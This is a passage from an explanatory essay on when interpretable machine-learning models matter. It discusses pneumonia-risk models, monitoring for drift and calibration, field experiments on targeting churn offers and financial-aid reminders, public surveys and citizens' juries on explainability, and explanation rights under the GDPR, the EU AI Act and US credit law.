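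Both tasks are artificial, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for. A hospital with a single diagnostic network has no list of candidate rules and no similar networks on which to check its forecasts. Li and colleagues also expect single heads to matter less in larger models. Causal tests may still be the better guide in other networks. Li and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that internal features that caused a model's answers predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that did not cause the answers.

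### Judging an explanation by its forecasts

Lee and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should judge an interpretation of a model by what it predicts. They require an interpretation to be falsifiable, to hold up when the analysis is repeated on different inputs, and to predict failures that nobody has yet observed.

They illustrate the difficulty with a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a researcher finds a unit in the network that always switches on before the model writes a masculine word. The unit might represent doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might represent men. Both interpretations fit everything the researcher has seen. They lead to different predictions for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, so the researcher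 can choose between them by giving the model such a sentence.

Real interpretations often fail this kind of test. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that seemed to control whether a language model refused a request. Researchers had found it using chat-formatted text, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text, so an engineer relying on it there would have had no warning. Lee and colleagues also rated four families of interpretation methods against their three requirements, and none clearly met all three.

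*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gave attention patterns its lowest rating, failing them on all three criteria. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the rating for prediction is too harsh, at least for small models and known rules. But it is reasonable for the way researchers have mostly used attention patterns, which is to illustrate what a model might be doing without making a prediction that could turn out wrong. The paper is a position paper with no new experiments, so its standard remains a proposal. To meet that standard with the pneumonia model, a doctor would have to do more than notice that the asthma term looks wrong. The doctor would have to predict, for example, that the model will underestimate deaths among asthmatics in a hospital that doesn't send them to intensive care, and somebody would have to check this against records from such a hospital.

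### Warnings that need no explanation

A hospital can also watch for trouble without understanding its model. The easiest method is to monitor the inputs for drift. A program compares recent patients with the training records and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. If 20% of the training patients were over 80, chance alone would rarely move the share among the next 1,000 patients by more than about 2.5 percentage points, so a rise to 26% would set off the alarm. The program doesn't need patients' outcomes, so it can react within days.

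But an alarm of this kind shows only that the inputs have changed. X-rays from a new hospital will nearly always differ from the old ones in brightness, labels or the position of the patient, and the monitor will raise many false alarms because it doesn't test whether the detector depends on those differences. It will also miss changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs themselves look the same. For example, if a hospital starts sending asthmatics home, patients with the same histories keep arriving, so the monitor raises no alarm.

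A calibration check compares forecast risks with actual outcomes, so it can detect a changed relation whatever the cause. But it can be done only after the outcomes are known, and an overall check can miss a serious error in a small group. Suppose a model forecasts 110 deaths among 1,000 patients. Fifty have asthma, and the model gives them a 5% risk when their real risk at home is 20%. Ten of them will then die instead of two or three. If the model is right about everybody else, the total will be about 118 deaths, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of eight. Checking the asthmatics separately after these deaths would reveal the problem, but somebody would need a reason to choose that group out of the hundreds they could check.

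Another method is to train several models on the same data and compare their outputs. If they agree on familiar cases but disagree on a new one, the training data probably don't determine the answer, and a person should review the case. This method uses the Rashomon effect and requires neither known outcomes nor access to the models' workings. It would have worked well on many of the bracket models, because they gave different answers to strings like ))((.

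The method fails when all the models have learned the same thing. Li and colleagues trained 60 one-layer models with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, and every one learned the counting rule. The models would have agreed on the unfamiliar strings, giving no warning to a user who wanted the nesting rule. In the pneumonia project, the rule learner and the logistic regression both concluded that asthma lowers risk, and so did the additive model twenty years later. Comparing them would have made the pattern look more trustworthy, because it was a real feature of the records. X-ray detectors that had all learned to read the same letters could also agree.

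### What somebody can know before the outcomes arrive

The asthma pattern is the clearest example of a failure that only an explanation could have exposed in time. The model was accurate and calibrated on the old records, other models made similar predictions, and the patients were not going to change. But using the model would have changed their treatment. To see the danger in advance, somebody has to know both that the model gives asthmatics a low risk and why so few of them died in the past. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example has the same structure.

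The model doesn't have to be readable for this. An analyst can take a black box, change "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record, and see whether the predicted risk falls. With 46 inputs she could try them all, and partial dependence plots, introduced in 2001, would automate much of this testing. With an X-ray, she first has to think of the letter or find it with a saliency map. If the cue is a blurred background, she may never think of it. With a readable model, she doesn't need to guess what to look for, as long as the model is short enough for her to read.

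An explanation is much less useful when the change comes from outside. If a new drug halves the deaths from pneumonia, the model will overestimate the risk, and studying its curves won't reveal that the drug is coming. A doctor who hears about the drug can foresee the error from her medical knowledge. Otherwise, the calibration check will reveal it after enough patients have recovered. A hospital would do well to have doctors review the whole model before anyone uses it, then use statistical checks for daily monitoring, with separate figures for any group the doctors worried about in their review.

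## Field experiments: acting on predicted risk or on predicted effect

A model can pass a hospital's review and stay accurate for years but still direct help to the wrong people, because the people at greatest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most. The invented phone company had this problem with customers who were moving abroad. Field experiments with real customers and students show how much this problem can matter.

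### Customers who are about to leave

Ascarza (2018) notes in *Retention Futility* that companies in many industries now try to prevent churn, the loss of customers. They usually begin by forecasting which customers are most likely to leave, and she used two field experiments to test whether those are the right customers to approach. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some members' renewal notices. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts.

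Ascarza then used customers' past behaviour to estimate how much the offer would change each one's chance of leaving, which she called sensitivity. Targeting by sensitivity instead of risk lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some cases, approaching the customers at highest risk increased churn, perhaps because the offer reminded people who had been paying out of habit that they could leave.

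These figures come from simulations using the two experiments' data, not from rival campaigns run side by side, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. Such simulations can be sound if the experiments assigned the offer at random. Suppose a rule would send the offer to group A but not to group B. Researchers can estimate what the rule would have achieved by looking at the members of A who happened to get the offer and the members of B who happened not to.

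Approaching people at high risk can still be better than doing nothing. In a randomised trial described in *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a large telecommunications company put some of its likely leavers on a list to receive a phone call. This lowered their churn by 1.9 percentage points from a baseline of 17.2%, so the company kept roughly one extra customer for every 53 it listed. The comparison is only among likely leavers, so it can't show whether calling customers at lower risk of leaving would have kept more.

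Choosing customers by an offer's effect on churn can lose money, even when that effect is estimated correctly. Suppose that a $20 offer lowers the risk of leaving by 15 points for a customer worth $50 and by 4 points for a customer worth $1,000. The company loses $12.50 on average by making the first offer and gains $20 by making the second. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* presents a method that ranks customers by the offer's effect on profit after its cost. During training, the method gives more weight to errors that would cost the company more money. In two field experiments, it produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

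### Reminding students to apply for aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, compared targeting rules in much more detail. American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, ran a randomised trial with 25,167 students at three community colleges who had not renewed by February. All of them received their college's usual emails, and half also received text messages and further emails that explained how to renew, offered help and warned that they could lose money.

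By the priority deadline of 30 June, 37% of the first group and 43% of the second had applied. A second trial in 2018, with 40,638 students at five colleges, found a larger increase, from 38% to 50%. Students could still apply after the deadline, so the trials measured how many applied early, not how many eventually received aid.

Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should remind if it could remind only half of them. They used the 2017 trial, which had the larger control group. One obvious rule is to forecast each student's chance of applying without a reminder and choose those with the lowest chance, since they have the most room to improve. The university could make that forecast from old records without running a trial.

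The table compares this rule with four others, using information available before the semester began. The second column gives the benefit each rule would achieve, as a share of the benefit of reminding everyone. The third, calculated from the second, shows how many more students would apply on time at a university with 10,000 students and enough reminders for 5,000.

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the full benefit | Extra students applying on time |
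|---|---|---|
| Lowest forecast chance of applying | under a third | about 200 |
| Chosen at random | half | about 345 |
| Largest effect, estimated by a causal forest | 68% | about 470 |
| Highest forecast chance of applying | over two-thirds | about 490 |
| Largest effect, estimated by a simple model built on the forecast | about 75% | about 520 |

Using a forecast to choose the students who seemed to need reminders most was considerably worse than choosing students at random. The same forecast was very useful when the university reversed the ranking. Both orders had seemed plausible beforehand, and only the trial could show which worked better.

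Athey and colleagues found the chance of applying easy to estimate, so an inaccurate forecast doesn't explain the failure. But the forecast contained no information about why a student was unlikely to apply. Some students had dropped out of college during the year. They could still apply for aid, and the reminders helped them, but less than they helped enrolled students. A student who has left college and one who keeps putting off the form might both have a 10% chance of applying, but a text message will presumably help the second more.

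The university may still most want to help the students with low forecasts. If so, it has reason to look for a different kind of help, since the reminders did comparatively little for them. Athey and colleagues suggest developing other messages for students who respond less to the existing ones.

### Why a simple model beat a direct estimate

The causal forest in the table is a learning algorithm for estimating effects. It grows 3,000 decision trees, each of which splits the students into groups so that the effect of the reminders differs as much as possible between groups. To estimate the effect on a new student, it gives each earlier student a weight based on how often the two land in the same group. It then takes the weighted application rate of the students who got reminders and subtracts the weighted rate of those who got none.

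Effects are harder to estimate than outcomes, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without reminders. In a group of 400 similar students, half of whom got reminders and about 40% of whom applied, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the average effect of 6.4 points. With so much noise, an algorithm that looks for groups with unusually large effects will find some by chance. When the forest estimated a difference of 10 points between the effects on two groups of students, the real difference was typically about 5.5 to 8 points.

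Athey and colleagues did better by combining the forecast with one assumption, that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. The odds are the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying. If a reminder multiplies the odds by 1.35, a student with a 50% chance of applying rises to about 57%, but one with a 5% chance rises only to 6.6%, and one with a 95% chance only to 96.2%. Reminders therefore help most when students are undecided, with a chance near 50%, and the rule selects those students first.

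This also helps explain why choosing the students with the highest forecasts worked fairly well. Only 37% of students applied without reminders, so probably few were almost certain to apply. The students with the highest forecasts would then mostly be those with middling chances of applying.

The simple model performed best because its assumption was roughly right for these students and the effects didn't vary much in other ways. In simulations by Athey and colleagues, the causal forest performed best when the effects varied three times as much as it had estimated, because the simple model couldn't represent the extra differences. When effects varied little, halving the number of students made the forest perform worse relative to the other methods. A third model, which used both the forecast and the forest's estimates, performed nearly as well as the better of the two in most of these simulations.

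None of these rules was used during the trial. Like Ascarza, Athey and colleagues estimated the results from data in which reminders had been assigned at random, and they tested each rule on students whose data they hadn't used to build it. They also note that the university had designed the reminders to work well on average. Targeting might have helped more if there had been different messages for different kinds of student.

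The trial measured the effect of the texts but did little to explain it. A forest of 3,000 trees is a black box, and even the simple model relies on a random forest for its forecasts. The university could use either model to decide whom to remind without knowing why the texts worked. To write a better text, it would need to know whether they worked by reminding students of the deadline, making the form seem easier or making students worry about losing money.

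### When a wrong score still ranks people well

Companies often use forecasts alone to choose which people to target, and Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that this may be more sensible than it looks. Suppose a company wants to make an offer to everyone whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point. It has to know whether a customer meets that threshold, but estimating the effect at five points when it is really two does no harm, because the company would make the offer either way.

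A biased estimate can therefore lead to better decisions than an unbiased one. Suppose the true effect on a customer is two points. A small experiment gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of two points, so it falls below the line and leads to the wrong decision about 31% of the time. The company's old sales records give an estimate that is too low by 0.4 points on average, because its salespeople chose whom to approach. But the standard error is only 0.4 points because the records are plentiful, so this estimate leads to the wrong decision about 7% of the time.

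If the bias were 1.2 points, the old records would lead to the wrong decision about 69% of the time, and adding more records of the same kind would make a mistake almost certain. The company can't learn the size of the bias from the old records. It needs an experiment or some knowledge of how the salespeople chose.

Fernández-Loría and Provost extend the argument to scores that don't estimate an effect. They used data from Criteo, an advertising platform that had shown adverts to a random 85% of about 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to estimate how much an advert raised each user's chance of buying, and another, using only the users who hadn't been shown an advert, to forecast who would buy without seeing one. On new users, targeting by the forecast produced at least as many purchases as targeting by the estimated effect, however many people the company chose to reach.

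The forecasting tree learned from about 1.7 million users and the causal tree from about 11 million. Both were single trees, so a more powerful causal method might have done better. But the result shows that a company can sometimes target well without any data on how people respond to its adverts.

Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, give conditions under which this works. The first is that a person's characteristics help predict the score and the effect only through a single underlying trait. For an advert, the trait might be how much a person already wants the product. The second is that the score and the effect rise and fall together as that trait changes.

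Advertising often comes close to meeting both conditions. Even the most likely buyers usually have only a few per cent chance of buying, so nobody is close to certain to buy. If an advert multiplies everyone's odds by 1.35, a person with a 1% chance gains about 0.3 points and a person with a 4% chance gains 1.3. Ranking people by their chance of buying then also ranks them by effect. The students' chances covered a much wider range, so they did not meet the second condition.

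A score can help decide whom to target even when it ranks some people in the wrong order. Fernández-Loría and Loría describe a nudge that multiplies the odds of making a desired choice by about 1.65, aimed at people whose chance of making it without the nudge is anywhere from zero to 60%. Everyone with a chance above 28% gains more than 11 percentage points, and everyone below gains less. A company that scores people by this chance can use a 28% cut-off to reach everyone who gains at least 11 points and no one else. But if it can reach only a few people and picks those with the highest scores, it will choose people near 60%, who gain about 11 points, over people near 44%, who gain more than 12.

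The same arithmetic suggests that targeting by risk should often work for churn. Where most customers would stay anyway, those at highest risk are closest to a 50% chance of staying, so an offer that multiplied everyone's odds of staying by the same number would help them most. The phone calls to likely leavers are consistent with this, but Ascarza's results are not, unless many of her customers were almost certain to leave. A more likely explanation for her results is that the offers appealed much more to some customers than to others with the same risk. For example, a little extra credit may keep a customer who is short of money but not one who is tired of bad reception.

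This breaks the first condition, because two traits now determine the effect. Fernández-Loría and Loría show that the ranking can still hold if people differ much more in how inclined they already are than in how strongly they respond, or if the two traits increase together. The second case helps some retailers, because their marketing has the largest effect on customers who already spend a lot.

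The successes that Fernández-Loría and Provost collect are weaker evidence than they may appear. In a food chain's campaign, adverts aimed at likely buyers increased the number of prospective new customers by 40% more than adverts shown to the general population. They also cite a telecommunications company whose churn forecasts helped raise by more than 50% the rate at which likely leavers topped up their accounts. Unlike the figures from Ascarza and the student study, neither of these compares targeting people by forecast with targeting them by estimated effect.

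### Actions that nobody has tried

Organisations are especially tempted to rely on a forecast when they have never tried the action, because they have no data on its effect. For example, the university could have used its records from before 2017 to predict which students were unlikely to apply, but not how those students would respond to the new texts.

A small trial can often show whether ranking people by the forecast will work. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that testing a targeting rule usually takes much less data than training a model to estimate effects. The student results imply that reminders raised applications by about 4 points in the half with the lowest forecasts and nearly 10 points in the other half. A trial with about 10,000 students would usually detect a difference that large, so the university could have discovered its mistake before adopting the rule everywhere. Ascarza's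 method also starts with a pilot, in which a company makes the offer to a random sample of its customers and uses the results to decide which of the others should get it.

Sometimes the outcome that matters takes too long to measure. Fernández-Loría and Loría imagine an official who has too few doses of a vaccine for a new respiratory disease and wants to give them to the people the vaccine would protect most from long-term illness. The official has data only on short-term survival. Ranking people by the vaccine's effect on survival could still be good enough if the same underlying vulnerability determined how much the vaccine helped with both outcomes. The official would have to rely on medical knowledge to judge whether it did.

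A government may also have good data on a programme, but from another country. Conditional cash transfers, for example, pay poor families if they do certain things, such as keeping their children in school. According to Liang, Gechter and colleagues found in 2019 that structural models gave better recommendations for such programmes in new contexts than black boxes did. A structural model's equations describe how people make decisions, for instance how a family weighs the wages a child could earn against the benefits of school.

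Wages, prices and the size of the payment can differ in the new country, but an analyst with equations for the family's decision can put in the new values and recalculate. Liang links the finding to the lottery experiments, where economic theories also had their advantage when the methods had to extrapolate.

The equations could still be wrong for the new country. A model that treats a payment as equivalent to wages will produce bad recommendations if parents there keep their daughters at home for reasons unrelated to money. Liang says more research is needed to establish how widely the advantage of economic models applies. A government with time for a pilot could use the structural model to choose which payments to try and then offer them in randomly chosen villages.

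## Surveys and law: when people are owed a reason

A student will probably ask why if a university uses a model to refuse her financial aid, but she is unlikely to ask if it leaves her off its list for text reminders. Researchers have asked the public how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, and some laws entitle people to one.

### What people say they want

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies, six in the United States and one in Britain. They called an AI system explainable if somebody could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. Participants were first told to assume the system was accurate, and rated how important explainability was for various uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average rating was 3.7 in representative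 samples from both countries. In an earlier American sample, the median rating was 5 for parole reviews and 2 for organising photographs.

People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce. Most of the scarce resources also involved high stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues varied the two separately in an experiment with 84 people. In one scenario, an AI system decided who got a flu vaccine. The flu was either mild or deadly, and the vaccine was either plentiful or limited. Across five such scenarios, high stakes raised the rating of how much explanations mattered by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. In another study, the average rating stayed above 3.7 whether the system was 60% or 90% accurate.

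People's answers changed when they had to choose between accuracy and explanation. They moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. In both a study of 112 people and a representative study of 1,344, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, towards accuracy. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 60% of people would have favoured accuracy and 40% explanation. High stakes and scarcity moved people further towards accuracy, although the same conditions had made them value explanations more. These shifts were tiny in the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

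A bank or hospital wouldn't face the choice that the slider presents. Nobody would use a system that was not at all accurate, and the best additive models lose much less accuracy than that. Someone who leaned towards accuracy on the slider might still accept a small loss to get a reason. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

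### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes 36 people who served on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, that roughly matched the English population. The jurors had five days to question expert witnesses and discuss four uses of AI, whereas survey participants answer within minutes. For each use, they voted anonymously for one of three systems.

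| Decision | Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | More accurate than an expert, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Judging whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

A partial explanation identified the important inputs but not how they affected the result. In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They noted that stroke patients seldom ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. In the hiring case, they doubted a job always had a single best candidate, and they thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to do better next time. In the criminal justice case, they thought an explanation could help an offender change, and they worried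 that biased records would lead to unfair decisions.

The stakes alone don't explain the jurors' votes, since a prediction about reoffending can also change someone's life. The jurors seem to have wanted explanations most when they distrusted the data or when the person affected could use the explanation. The result for jobs is less certain than the others, because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three.

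The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from rejected applicants or offenders. Van der Veer and colleagues chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so these levels may not match those of real systems.

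Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians weren't asked to give up any accuracy for it. Doctors may also have to justify a recommendation to a patient or answer for it if it is wrong.

All these choices were hypothetical, and people may act differently when they use a system. Nussberger and colleagues mention an experiment in which people avoided a joke recommender's advice because they found it opaque, even though they knew it was more accurate than human recommenders. A preference for explanations also doesn't show that explanations help. Clinicians who saw a heat map still made many more mistakes with a biased model than they did without help.

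### Aspirin and the refused loan

The jurors' attitude to stroke diagnosis resembles an argument that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They have good reason to use both because there is evidence that patients benefit. Medical theories, meanwhile, have sometimes supported treatments that turned out to do harm. London concluded that medicine should judge a model by carefully testing how well it performs, and shouldn't give up accuracy for an explanation.

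A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, but a test on held-out records measures only how well a model predicts. The pneumonia model could have passed such a test and still led a hospital to send asthmatics home. For the comparison with lithium to hold, researchers would have to test the use of the model in a randomised trial, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

Even a good trial covers only the conditions in which researchers ran it. Nussberger and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people accept without understanding them. A drug whose mechanism is unknown may be safe alone but dangerous when combined with another. Similarly, a diagnostic model could work well until a hospital combined it with a second model that decides who gets a scarce treatment.

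A successful trial is also a poor answer to a woman who has been refused a loan, because it shows how the model does on average and she wants to know whether it was right about her. Suppose her credit record lists a debt she has already paid. She can send proof of payment if the bank's letter mentions the debt, but if the letter mentions only her low score, she doesn't know what to dispute.

Giving reasons could therefore make the whole procedure more accurate even if the model is less accurate. Suppose that a black box wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 applicants and a readable model wrongly refuses 320. If the readable model's reasons let 15% of those 320 people prove the mistake, 272 wrongful refusals remain. But a post-hoc explanation might provide usable reasons for the black box's decisions too, and neither the surveys nor the juries measured how often people succeed in correcting a decision.

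Having to give reasons also makes it harder for officials to blame a model for their own choices. Nussberger and colleagues recall a plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but the algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

### What European data law requires

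The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions that computers make without human involvement, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, which isn't binding.

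A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation, because people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

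A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't follow them. A company can't withhold an explanation on the grounds that its model is complex. If it claims that the disputed information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

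A company can meet these requirements with a black box. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can find this out by changing one item in an applicant's record and running the model again. It might then tell the man with three credit cards that it would have accepted him with two. Unlike a LIME approximation, this statement is exactly true of the model. But many other changes might also have reversed the decision, and the bank could choose to mention one that he has no grounds to dispute.

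A post-hoc explanation that named the wrong data would fail, since it wouldn't describe what the company did. An interpretable model doesn't guarantee compliance either. A bank that sent an applicant all 56 terms of an additive model would tell him exactly how it calculated his score, but the Court probably wouldn't consider the explanation concise and intelligible.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

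The right to information under the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, according to the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right applies to most of the systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and several uses in criminal justice. Emergency triage is also on the list, but most diagnostic software is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so Article 86 doesn't cover it. The law makes roughly the same distinction as the jurors.

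Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect before December 2027. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. But the postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that until they apply, no system legally counts as high-risk and nobody can use the right.

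The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, a bank could introduce a scoring model in 2026, leave its design unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

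Article 86 does not rule out a black-box model with a post-hoc explanation, but explaining the model may cover only part of what the person is owed. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate after seeing a low score and reading her application. A SHAP chart can show which inputs lowered the score, but only the recruiter can explain how much the score mattered to the decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

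The American duty is narrower and more specific. As van der Veer and colleagues note, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan. A lender could meet this duty by citing only the applicant's number of credit cards, but not by saying only that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on the rules describes how a lender with a points system can choose which factors to cite. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the average applicant gets 30 points for income and 20 for the number of credit cards, while the man with three cards gets 25 and 5. He falls short by 5 points on income and 15 on cards, so the bank should list the cards first.

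A bank with an additive model can do this by subtraction if the model has no terms for pairs of inputs. A black box doesn't give separate points for each factor, but SHAP scores also start from the average. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, so a lender has a reasonable case for using SHAP scores.

The letter may name the wrong factor. When inputs are related, as income and savings usually are, some versions of SHAP attribute part of one input's effect to the other. A letter could then cite an applicant's savings even though the model did not use them. A lender can avoid this by choosing a version that assigns no effect to unused inputs, or by using an additive model.
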